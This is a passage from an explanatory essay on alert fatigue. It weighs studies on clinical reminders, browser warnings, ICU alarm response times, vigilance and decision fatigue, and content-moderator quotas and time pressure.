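| 100 more visits per year | 1.01 | 1.00–1.02 |
| One more group of illnesses per patient | 0.49 | 0.23–1.03 |
| One more drug warning per visit | 1.91 | 1.39–2.64 |

A ratio of 0.70 means acceptance falls by 30% of its current level, not by 30 percentage points. A clinician who accepts 20% of reminders would accept 14% with one more reminder per visit and about 10% with two more. If the share of repeated reminders rose from 26% to 46%, acceptance would fall from 20% to about 13%.

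Clinicians' workload, whether measured by visits or by patients, didn't predict how often they accepted reminders. Higher illness counts predicted lower acceptance on their own, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance once the model included the other predictors.

For drug warnings, the estimated effect of repeats was similar but too uncertain to be conclusive, because acceptance was already near zero and could hardly fall further. Nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as doctors to accept these warnings, but still accepted only about 0.9% of them. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or rely more on the software because they have less training in pharmacology.

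### What the comparison cannot establish

These results fit the overload explanation better than the desensitization one, but the study was observational. Clinicians who received more reminders may also have had patients with more problems, which would leave less time for preventive care. The last row of the table shows that clinicians who received more drug warnings accepted *more* reminders, which is odd if alerts of all kinds overload people. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many medicines, explains this association. If an unmeasured factor can nearly double acceptance, another might account for some of the 30% drop.

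Even if extra reminders do lower acceptance, clinicians' judgement may not have got worse. They may have time to act on only a fixed number of reminders per visit. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. With one more reminder and the same number accepted, the acceptance rate would fall to 3.2/4.2, or 76%, of its earlier level, which is well within the confidence interval for the observed 70%. It is hard to tell from the data whether clinicians are paying less attention or doing the most important things first and running out of time.

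Sound judgment could also explain why clinicians accept fewer repeated alerts. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode 88% of its repeats for the same patient, and for drug warnings the figure was 99.9%. These later overrides are correct if the first was correct and nothing about the patient has changed. But a doctor who was wrong the first time will probably repeat the mistake, and the acceptance rate will look the same.

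Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell appropriate overrides from inappropriate ones and had no information on interruptions or time pressure. They also measured work in yearly totals, which would miss a single overloaded afternoon. And because they compared average acceptance rates across clinicians, their results don't show that the same clinician responded worse during a visit with more alerts.

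An earlier chart review they cite addresses the most serious of these gaps. Experts judged which overrides of drug-interaction warnings were inappropriate, and the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. Because this finding concerns wrong answers and not just low acceptance, it's better evidence that many trivial alerts hide the important ones. However, an influential review of prescribing alerts found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

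### A weak test of desensitization

The evidence against desensitization is much thinner than the evidence about overload. To follow an alert from its first appearance, the researchers needed reminders that were new, stayed in use for at least six months and reached enough clinicians. Only six reminders qualified, and the analysis covered 46 clinicians. Acceptance of one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, peaked early and then dropped, but later in the season more of these patients would already have had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

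Six reminders are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The clinicians had also seen other reminders before these. Someone who has already dismissed thousands of similar boxes may treat a new one the same way from the first day, leaving no early peak to measure. Ancker and colleagues similarly note that heavy exposure may have left little room for further desensitization.

An earlier experiment by Embi and Leonard did find a decline. Alerts in the medical record asked doctors to consider patients for a clinical trial, and the response rate fell steadily from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. Doctors may tire of these requests faster than they tire of advice about their own patients, because recruiting for research is a favour to someone else.

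### Habituation in the brain and over the week

The psychological process behind desensitization is habituation. It is one of the simplest forms of learning, and it is usually useful because it lets people ignore unimportant repeated stimuli, such as the hum of a refrigerator. A habituated response typically recovers, at least partly, after a break from the stimulus. A reasoned decision to ignore a warning should not fade in this way, because a doctor who has concluded that the warning is worthless has no new reason to read it after a weekend away.

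Much of the direct evidence comes from research on computer security warnings. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures brain activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later exposures. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) call this kind of reduced response to a repeated stimulus repetition suppression.

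A single scanner session might not show how people respond to warnings over a working week, so Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, ran a five-day experiment using fMRI and eye tracking. They found that the pattern of habituation held across the week. The researchers, quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018), said that attention recovered overnight, when people saw no warnings, but not enough to offset the decline over the week.

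On its own, the overnight recovery could also mean that people were tired by the end of each session. This is less likely because attention held up much better when the warning changed its appearance each time, and general tiredness should have reduced attention to those warnings too.

Brain activity is still an awkward measure of whether a warning works, because less activity may mean that people are ignoring the warning or that they now need less effort to recognise it. The Boing Boing headline goes too far, since a weaker visual response isn't a failure to perceive. People's behaviour is more informative. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) added a three-week field experiment with permission warnings. Users followed the warnings substantially less often as the weeks passed, but the decline was much slower for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.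 Since the researchers changed the warnings' appearance and not their number, this is good evidence that familiarity itself made people less careful.

Ancker and colleagues calculated acceptance month by month, which could hide such a rapid decline. If most of the decline happens within the first few exposures, as it did in the scanner, a clinician could become habituated to a new reminder during its first week. The first monthly figure would then already be low, and later months would look flat. The decline may be slower in practice, because dismissing a medical reminder takes more thought than looking at a picture of one, but monthly averages are a poor way to measure its speed.

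### Browser users who heed their warnings

In the largest field study of browser warnings, users heeded most warnings about malicious software and phishing (fake sites that steal passwords), although the laboratory results might suggest that people end up ignoring every familiar warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data that Firefox and Chrome collected on more than 25 million warnings shown to ordinary users. It reported the click-through rate, which is the share of warnings that users dismiss to continue to the website and the browser equivalent of an override rate. For malicious software and phishing warnings, the rate was about a tenth in Firefox and a quarter in Chrome.

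Users ignored SSL warnings more often. Browsers show these when they can't establish a trusted, encrypted connection to a site, which may mean that an attacker is intercepting the traffic or just that the site's owner has made a mistake. Firefox users clicked through a third of them, and Chrome users clicked through 70.2%. WeLiveSecurity's *Warning fatigue means browser users ignore up to 70% of security alerts* (2013) took its headline from the Chrome figure, which was the highest. The article also quotes the researchers' more careful interpretation that users might be ignoring valid warnings, or that Chrome might be causing warning fatigue by annoying them with invalid ones.

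Akhawe and Felt concluded that security warnings can be effective in practice. Their data give the average response to each kind of warning but don't track individuals as they see more warnings, so the data neither confirm nor refute habituation. Despite whatever habituation exists, at least three-quarters of the malware and phishing warnings in both browsers stopped the user from going on.

Users also seem to take the circumstances into account. In *Your Reputation Precedes You*, Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues examined why Chrome users clicked through about a fifth of malware warnings, and found that the response depended on the user's browsing history. Someone who has used a site safely for years has some reason to doubt a sudden warning about it, so the doubt isn't a reflex. It may still be a mistake, since attackers also break into reputable sites.

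### Doctors who no longer rely on the alerts

Click records leave out what the person was thinking. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). Some doctors described not noticing alerts. Others recognised an alert from its title or colour and dismissed it without reading the rest. The doctors most consistently found alerts tiring when they took real effort to understand. In some cases, they eventually gave up trying and dismissed these alerts quickly too.

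Several participants reported less fatigue from alerts they considered useless. One said of the alerts in the hospital's record system that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". This is a problem for anyone who measures alert fatigue by asking people how tired they feel. A doctor who has stopped reading alerts may feel no fatigue, yet have severe alert fatigue by a definition based on correct responses. The doctor would feel the same if the alerts really were worthless and ignoring them did patients no harm.

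Override rates can also make alerts seem less useful than they are. Some doctors said certain alerts were useful even though they quickly overrode them, because the alerts made them think briefly about the prescription. Newton and colleagues therefore recommend using doctors' own reports alongside data from the software. This would be better than using override rates alone, but identifying the wrong decisions would still require a chart review.

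Interview participants rarely complained about the total number of alerts unless these were repetitive, irrelevant or arrived several at once, which is close to what Ancker and colleagues found in their records. Some had started reading alerts again after changing roles or making a mistake, but went back to dismissing them when nothing further went wrong. This looks like the recovery and renewed decline in the security experiments, although a frightening mistake, unlike a night's rest, gives a doctor a reason to pay attention.

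The habit may form even without repeated exposure to an alert. New doctors described learning that alerts were an inconvenience by watching colleagues complain about them and click through them. A doctor could pick up the habit this way in the first week, before seeing any particular warning often enough to become habituated to it. New staff would then show no early peak in acceptance of a new reminder, even though they were dismissing it out of habit.

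The 20 doctors were a convenience sample, and the researchers did not observe them at work or examine their use of the software. The interviews are better evidence about alerts that doctors consciously dismiss than about those they never notice, since people can't describe a warning they didn't see.

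## Intensive care alarms and the length of the shift

Unlike a prescribing warning, which appears only when a doctor orders something, a bedside monitor can raise an alarm at any moment, often with nobody in the room. The monitor tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and raises an alarm when a reading crosses a limit or its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. A nurse then has to decide whether to go and look, and how soon.

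Hospital wards are a good place to study time on duty, the third of the four causes, because nurses work shifts of eight to twelve hours and researchers can time their responses. But a tired nurse in the tenth hour of a shift has also heard ten hours of alarms, and either could explain a slow response. The difference matters because quieter monitors won't do much for a nurse who is simply tired, nor will a shorter shift help much if the nurse has learned that the alarms rarely mean anything.

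### How many alarms there are, and how many are false

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms in 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The audible alarms averaged 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

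The researchers checked 12,671 alarms by hand, about 0.5% of the total, and found that 88.8% were false. These alarms covered six abnormal heart rhythms that the hospital considered important enough for an audible alarm. Four nurse scientists compared each alarm with the patient's heart tracing and, when needed, with blood pressure and oxygen readings. They didn't check the alarms for vital signs, such as low oxygen, so it's unknown how many of those were false.

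One patient generated 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms because some electrodes gave a weak signal and the monitor kept missing heartbeats. But this patient doesn't explain the overall result, because even if all 5,725 were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping, to 97% for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm. A nurse who runs to the first kind of alarm and responds more slowly to the second is acting sensibly, because the first is much more often real.

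Even true alarms often need no response. Drew's team confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 of the 168 episodes lasted 30 seconds or more, and guidelines don't recommend drug treatment for shorter ones. Another patient, with a persistent irregular heartbeat, averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days because nobody adjusted the monitor's settings. Like the benign triggers in security work, these alarms were accurate but gave the staff no new information.

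Many alarms also stop by themselves. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds or less, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*. Most would have ended if a nurse there had waited half a minute before getting up, so a short delay is poor evidence that someone has stopped paying attention.

### Slower responses to patients with many alarms

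In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues tested whether many useless alarms make nurses slower to answer the next one. They placed up to six cameras in each patient's room at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours. Half of the patients were in intensive care and half were on a general ward.

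The cameras recorded 5,070 alarms. Researchers watched the recordings and judged whether each alarm was actionable, meaning that it was correct and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. Among alarms about the patient's condition rather than equipment faults, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on the ward were non-actionable.

The researchers then took potentially critical alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room, and measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a door or window. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient over the previous 120 minutes. This left 647 alarms, with the following results:

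| Non-actionable alarms in the past two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, typical responses took ten times as long for the patients with the most alarms as for those with the fewest. On the ward, the median response was shortest in the group with the most alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower. The researchers' statistical model estimates that ward response times rose steadily with the number of alarms, from 7.7 to 11.5 to 15.6 minutes. However, the model assumes that more alarms lengthen all response times by the same factor, which did not happen on the ward.

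The group with 80 or more alarms was also small, with 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward. The researchers chose that cut-off to pick out the top 5% of patients, so these alarms probably came from very few people.

The biggest weakness is that the sample was too small to adjust for differences between patients or nurses. Suppose a nurse spends an hour with a very sick child while the sensor on another child's finger works loose. The second child's monitor raises one alarm after another, and the nurse takes a long time to come. The alarms piled up because the nurse was away, and they did not cause the slow response. A single visit also ends the wait for every alarm that went off since the nurse left, so one long absence can produce many slow responses.

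Bonafide and colleagues wrote that alarm fatigue could explain their findings, and asked for a larger study that took workload into account.

### Slower responses later in the shift

Bonafide led that larger study at the same hospital and published it in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2017. According to *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, a summary by the hospital's own CHOP Research Institute, the team filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses in one inpatient unit for 551 hours. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable.

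This time the researchers could examine many possible influences at once. Their model has roughly this form:

log(response time) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (hours into the shift) + *b*₂ × (recent non-actionable alarms) + … + random variation

With the other factors held constant, the number of non-actionable alarms the nurse had been exposed to in the previous 120 minutes was not associated with response time. But each additional hour of the shift was associated with a 15% longer response time, which the research institute describes as getting "a little bit slower" each hour. These increases compound, so the expected response time grows by a factor of 1.15⁶, or about 2.3, between the second and the eighth hour.

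| | 2015 study | 2017 study |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses and hours of video | 36 nurses, 210 hours | 38 nurses, 551 hours |
| Setting | Children's intensive care and a ward | One inpatient unit |
| Whose recent alarms counted | The patient's | The nurse's |
| Adjustment for other factors | None | Several patient and nurse factors |
| More alarms in the past two hours | Slower responses | No association |
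| Each further hour of the shift | Not analysed | 15% longer responses |

The two studies measured exposure differently as well as differing in size, so the larger one may not have corrected the smaller. If a nurse has one patient whose monitor alarms constantly and another whose monitor is mostly quiet, the 2015 measure gives the two rooms very different exposures, while a count for the nurse is the same for both.

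If the alarms wore the nurse down in general, responses to both children should get slower, and both studies should detect it. If the nurse has only learned that one child's monitor is unreliable, only responses to that child should get slower, which the 2015 study would detect but the 2017 study could easily miss. The results fit the second explanation better, although the differences in setting and adjustment could also account for them.

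The finding about the shift is more convincing than the 2015 result because the researchers adjusted for more factors, but it comes from one unit in one hospital, and the researchers didn't assign nurses to different hours. Late in a shift, a nurse may have notes to finish, and knows the patients better than at the start. The time of day also changes the work. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a study of intensive care nurses, found that about 60% of alarms occurred during morning shifts, which its authors link to doctors' rounds, procedures and visitors.

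The 2017 study also can't rule out a slower effect of exposure. A two-hour alarm count doesn't measure the effect of hearing alarms for ten years. Nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than the rest, which may be because they were more cautious or hadn't yet learned how rarely an alarm matters. When more than 99% of alarms are non-actionable, experienced nurses may expect so little of any alarm that another busy two hours makes no difference.

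### Nurses are quick when it matters most

Nurses answered alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. CHOP Research Institute reports that nurses took less than a minute on average to respond to actionable alarms. They also responded faster when a child had no family at the bedside, which makes sense because a parent in the room can call for help.

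The nurses responded to alarms selectively, which suggests they had not stopped noticing them. Healio reports that the researchers attribute the selectivity to rules of thumb nurses use to judge which alarms matter. If alert fatigue is defined as a fall in correct responses, a nurse who takes ten minutes to respond to a harmless alarm hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

There were only 50 actionable alarms, though, too few to tell whether nurses also answered those more slowly as the shift went on. Nurses may also watch the sickest children more closely and so be nearby when a serious alarm sounds. The quick responses would then reflect good planning, but a child whose condition worsened unexpectedly might still wait a long time.

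Nurses' self-reports don't settle the effect of working time either. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* used a questionnaire to survey 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate difference, and days worked per month is a poor guide to how tired someone is at the end of a shift.

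### Fewer alarms without faster responses

If the number of alarms slows nurses down, cutting it should make them faster. Harlem Hospital in New York tried this in its 20-bed adult intensive care unit. Staff identified the three devices with the most alarms (heart monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators), changed their default limits so they would sound less often, and taught colleagues that the remaining alarms were more urgent.

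MDedge's conference report *Alarm reductions don’t improve ICU response times* (2017) says that alarms fell from 4.5 to 1.3 per patient per hour. But the share of responses within 60 seconds also fell, from 60% one month into the programme to 12% after four months. Afua Kunadu, who presented the study, suggested that staff were still conditioned to expect useless alarms, and that changing this might take years.

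This roughly fits the cry-wolf effect, since distrust of an alarm can outlast the false alarms that caused it. However, accounts of the study differ. Medical Xpress' *You rang?* (2017), which carries the conference organiser's press release, says only that response time did not improve. HealthExec quotes a passage saying that alarm frequency "and response time decreased significantly", which would normally mean responses got faster.

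The study also had no comparison unit, and the team collected its data in 20-minute observation periods. With 20 patients and 1.3 alarms per patient per hour, one period would contain about nine alarms. The 60% figure comes from a month into the programme, when the training was fresh, so some of the later drop may be enthusiasm wearing off. None of the three accounts gives the share of remaining alarms that were actionable, and if most were not, staff had little reason to respond faster.

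The study shows that fewer alarms don't guarantee faster responses, but it is weak evidence that reducing alarms slows responses. It also covers only four months, which may be too short for staff to learn that the alarms have become more reliable.

### What happens to the patients

Concern about alarms comes largely from reports of deaths. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* cites 98 alarm-related incidents that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recorded between January 2009 and June 2012. The patient died in 80 of them. The Commission named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor.

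Investigators usually have to infer why staff missed an alarm. Drew and colleagues describe a patient who died in 2010 after several alarms for a low heart rate. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and the federal agency that investigated took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. That may be right, but staff who were out of earshot or busy with another emergency would not remember the alarms either.

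Most research on reducing alarms has not measured whether patients do better. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a 2026 review of nine studies in intensive care, found that the interventions mainly reduced alarms and alarm fatigue and improved nurses' knowledge and practices. The reviewers warn against claiming that the interventions made patients safer, because the studies rarely assessed patient outcomes. This gap matters because raising an alarm limit removes useless alarms but may also delay a necessary one.

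Studies of wearable monitors do report patient outcomes, though they test the effect of adding monitoring. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies from 19 countries. The devices consistently helped staff recognise earlier that a patient was getting worse. Effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care were mixed, and some hospitals had trouble with too many alarms. The review can't establish whether alarm overload cancelled out the benefit of earlier detection, because it did not assess the quality of the studies and because a transfer to intensive care can be a good result if it happens in time.

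### The vigilance decrement

The best-established effect of time on a task is the vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces the research to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why British airmen missed German submarines on their radar screens. In the experiments he published in 1948, people watched a simulated radar display for infrequent signals. Their accuracy dropped markedly within the first 30 minutes, as *Wearable Sensor Fusion for Psychophysiological Arousal Recognition in Air Traffic Control* recounts. Many later experiments have found the same pattern.

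Psychologists disagree about the cause. Overload theories hold that keeping watch is hard work and uses up limited mental resources faster than the person can replenish them. Underload theories hold that the task is so monotonous that attention drifts. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* points out that early underload theories, which blamed falling arousal, couldn't explain why people find these tasks tiring and stressful. Later versions based on mind wandering explain this better.

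Researchers can test the theories by making the task harder. If people run out of resources, a more demanding task should exhaust them sooner, whereas a bored person might benefit from having more to do. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* describes experiments in which accuracy fell more steeply when people also had to hold locations in memory, which supports the overload theories. But Dewis and colleagues found that mind wandering accounted for much of the low-prevalence effect in their search task. Both processes could operate in the same person, since a task can be both dull and exhausting.

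The vigilance decrement probably explains little of the slowdown among the nurses in Philadelphia. Mackworth's observers had to notice a faint signal themselves, but a bedside monitor detects the signal and sounds an alarm. On the ward in the 2015 study, most clinical alarms also sent a message to the nurse's phone. The nurses had to decide whether to stop what they were doing and go to the room. Detection in Mackworth's experiments also dropped within half an hour, whereas the nurses' response times lengthened over a whole shift. A technician who spends hours watching a bank of screens is much more like Mackworth's observers than a nurse is.

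### Decision fatigue and its failed tests

Decision fatigue is the idea that the mental effort of making many decisions makes later ones worse. It seems to describe the nurses' situation better, because each alarm requires a choice. It is also a popular explanation for careless approvals late in the day, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the vigilance decrement.

In a well-known 2011 study of Israeli parole judges, Danziger and colleagues found that prisoners were much more likely to get parole if the judges saw them early in the day or just after a food break. The researchers argued that tired judges fell back on the easier and safer option of keeping the prisoner in jail.

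This interpretation requires the order of cases to be unrelated to their merits. If prisoners with weak cases tended to come last before each break, the approval rate would fall during every session and recover afterwards, even if the judges never tired. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) raises this problem about much of the research on decision fatigue, because somebody usually schedules the cases in advance. It reports that critics of the parole study mainly argued that the study overestimated the effect. An unpublished replication found a weaker effect, and later studies of judges have had mixed results.

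Medical studies have similar problems. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites research in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on, and more opioids for back pain by the end of the day. Tired doctors might well choose the quicker option, but patients who come late in the day may also have different complaints. Researchers have taken more prescriptions, fewer operations and more urgent referrals as evidence of fatigue, and they can interpret almost any change that way after the fact.

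Andersson and colleagues designed their study to avoid these problems. They used 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses used a five-point scale to rate how urgently each caller needed care. The researchers published their predictions and methods before they had access to the data. They expected tired nurses to choose their own most common rating more often and, as a precaution, to rate cases as more urgent.

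The main comparison used weekday afternoons, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlap. On average, nurses on the morning shift had been at work for 6.5 hours and had taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had been there for just over half an hour and had taken about four. Both groups took calls from the same queue in an essentially random order, so the tired nurses didn't get a different kind of patient. A second comparison covered busy runs of calls before and after a break.

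Neither prediction held in either comparison. In each of the four main tests, the data were more than 22 times as probable if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. In an earlier set of calls, the researchers had used time of day as a stand-in for fatigue, a common method, and found a pattern that looked like decision fatigue. That pattern could have come from changes in who was calling, so many earlier results are doubtful.

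The figure of 22 makes the result sound more decisive than it is. It depends on which effect sizes the researchers' model treated as plausible beforehand, and the model gave most of its weight to effects larger than the entire 0-to-4 urgency scale. A comparison with effects that large would favour no effect even if a small one existed. The study had a good chance of detecting an effect half the size of one reported earlier among surgeons, so it is strong evidence against large effects. Andersson and colleagues accept that a weaker effect, or one limited to certain jobs, could still exist.

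The researchers also didn't measure whether the ratings were correct. A tired nurse who mixed up urgent and minor cases could produce the same average rating as a rested one. And the work was very different from clicking through permission prompts. Nurses took about 21 calls in a typical shift, spoke to each patient for several minutes and usually had a few minutes between calls.

Financial forecasts test accuracy more directly because the correct answer eventually becomes known. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including a study of 605,835 forecasts of company earnings. Analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on shortcuts. This is probably better evidence for decision fatigue than the parole study, but analysts can choose which companies to forecast first. If they start with the ones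 they know best, their later forecasts would be worse even without fatigue.

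## Content moderation queues and the time given to each decision

Content moderators decide whether posts, pictures and videos break a platform's rules. A Facebook moderator in Dublin had 30 to 60 seconds for each post, while the Swedish advice-line nurses spent several minutes on each call. The Facebook figure comes from Christopher Gray, a former moderator interviewed for *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?*, a New York University report (Barrett, 2020). Moderators' work is useful for studying time pressure, the last of the four causes. Unlike the other three, time pressure can worsen even the first decision of the day, before the reviewer gets tired, bored or used to the material.

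### How a queue gets out of hand

Suppose that a single moderator decides 60 posts an hour on average, and that posts arrive at random. The mean time a post spends in the system, from arrival to decision, is

*W* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the service rate (how many posts the moderator can decide per hour) and *λ* is the arrival rate. A new post finds an average of *L* posts ahead of it. The moderator needs 1/*μ* hours for each of those and for the new post itself, so *W* = (*L* + 1)/*μ*. The average number of posts in the system is also the arrival rate multiplied by the average stay, so *L* = *λW*. Putting the second equation into the first gives the formula.

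With 50 arrivals an hour, the mean time is 1/10 of an hour, or 6 minutes. With 57, it is 1/3 of an hour, or 20 minutes, so a 14% rise in posts more than triples the delay. At 59 arrivals an hour, the mean time is a full hour, and at 60 the queue grows without limit. The moderator needs spare time to catch up after a busy spell because they can't save up quiet minutes beforehand.

The formula assumes that decision times vary widely and that the moderator takes posts in order of arrival. Platforms have thousands of moderators and put urgent material first, so real delays will differ, but they also rise steeply as the workload approaches capacity. A post that promotes violence may stay visible during the delay, so managers have good reason to want the queue short.

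### Less time for each post

A moderator can keep the queue from growing by spending less time on each post. An eight-hour day allows 72 seconds per post for 400 posts, but only 24 seconds for 1,200. A manager will notice a growing queue the same afternoon, but won't see that decisions have got worse unless somebody checks them.

People tend to make more mistakes when they hurry, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. Researchers can measure it by making people answer at a signal. A volunteer watches moving dots and has to report their direction as soon as a tone sounds, which may be a fraction of a second or a few seconds after the dots appear. At the shortest delays, people do little better than guess. As the delay grows, their accuracy climbs steeply and then levels off.

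A simple model accounts for the climb. If every second of looking adds an equal and independent piece of evidence, sensitivity grows with the square root of the time:

*d′*(*t*) = *k*√*t*

Cutting the time from 72 seconds to 24 then divides *d′* by √3. The reviewer in the first section's example caught 80% of dangerous requests, with a *d′* of about 2.9. With a third of the time, that *d′* would fall to about 1.7. If the reviewer still stopped 2% of the harmless requests, the catch rate would drop to about 35%.

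This model does not level off, so it exaggerates the loss for any post that people can judge at a glance. Most nudity probably takes a few seconds to recognise. But to judge a threat in regional slang, a moderator may have to look up a word or read the rest of the conversation, and 24 seconds may not be enough for either.

Barrett's interviewees reported loads of 60 to 1,000 posts a day, all below the heavier of the two examples. The times in the last column don't account for breaks, so the real times were shorter.

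| Posts per eight-hour day | Where the number comes from | Seconds per post |
|---|---|---|
| 60–80 | Valera Zaicev's first target | 360–480 |
| 350 | Zaicev's later target | 82 |
| 400 | Worked example | 72 |
| 600–800 | Gray's usual load | 36–48 |
| 1,000 | Gray, when the queue backed up | 29 |
| 1,200 | Worked example | 24 |

Zaicev reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics, which often needed careful reading in several languages. He told Barrett that quality fell when his target rose to 350, and that moderators under this kind of pressure tend to leave up material that perhaps should come down. In signal detection terms, they miss more violations.

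His account is plausible, but it is one person's testimony and several things changed at once. His employer, the contractor CPL, had moved him out of Facebook's offices, where he had been able to ask staff who knew the region. He says his new supervisors didn't know the local slurs or the dangerous organisations, and quality auditors began to check his work more intensively. Any of these changes could have made his decisions worse. The original target also left him time for the library and the gym, so he can't have spent six to eight minutes on every post.

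### Quotas and audits

In the system Barrett describes, a post reached a moderator after a user reported it or an AI system flagged it. Software sorted the posts into queues for subjects such as pornography, hate speech and graphic violence. The moderator chose "ignore", "delete" or "disturbing"; choosing "disturbing" left the post up behind a warning. Team leaders set a daily "game plan" for how many posts each person should get through. Facebook denied that its contractors enforced quotas and said they encouraged reviewers to take as much time as they needed. Gray was suing Facebook and CPL over the psychological effects of the job when he described his targets, so records would be useful for checking his account.

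Public totals don't show how many items a moderator typically reviews in a day. In 2020, users and AI systems reported more than three million items a day on Facebook alone, and about 15,000 people moderated Facebook and Instagram. This works out to roughly 200 items per moderator per day, far below Gray's 600 to 800. But the average includes moderators who had the day off and those who worked on much slower queues, as Zaicev did.

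Quality auditors then rechecked some of the decisions. Facebook generally aimed for 98% accuracy, and the auditors counted even a correct decision as an error if the moderator picked the wrong reason for it from a long menu. Gray and another Dublin moderator, Sean Burke, say they lost their jobs because their scores slipped to the mid-90s.

The system counts a moderator's decision as an error when an auditor disagrees with it, though the auditor may be wrong. Gray once deleted a picture of a motionless baby under an adult's foot, which he took to show a violent death. The auditor found too little evidence that the baby was dead, restored the picture and marked Gray down. Moderators could dispute these marks, so their final scores depended partly on how hard they argued. Clifford Jeudy, who worked in Tampa, estimates that he got two-thirds of his errors overturned, a rate that would raise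 an initial score of 94% to 98%.

### Distress and accuracy

Moderators also see material that can make them ill. This is a separate issue from the quality of their decisions, though discussions of their work often treat the illness as evidence that they decide poorly. Gray and Burke told Barrett about nightmares, anxiety and unwanted memories of what they had seen, and both reported a diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder. In May 2020, Facebook, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay $52 million to settle an American lawsuit that covered more than 10,000 current and former moderators. This is serious evidence of harm, which matters equally whether or not the moderators' decisions were correct.

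Barrett's interviews don't establish that distress lowers accuracy, though it could, for instance if a moderator looks away from a video before the decisive moment. Gray and Burke had both symptoms and falling audit scores, but they also had high targets and disputed audits, and nobody compared their scores with those of colleagues who stayed well. Jeudy instead blames the constant quarrels over audit marks for interfering with the quality of his work.

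Measures that protect moderators can also increase time pressure if their targets don't fall. YouTube has said that its moderators may not review content for more than five hours a day, according to Digital Trends. With an unchanged target of 400 posts a day, a five-hour limit would cut the time for each post from 72 seconds to 45.

### Error rates and who measures them

In a 2018 white paper, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, conceded that moderators make the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculates that this would mean 300,000 mistakes a day if they reviewed three million posts. The admission is unusually frank, but the error rate is hard to reconcile with an accuracy goal of 98%. Auditors also counted wrong reasons as errors, so their error rate should have been higher than the one Zuckerberg gave. Successful disputes may explain some of the gap, or Facebook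 may have set a goal that its moderators were far from meeting.

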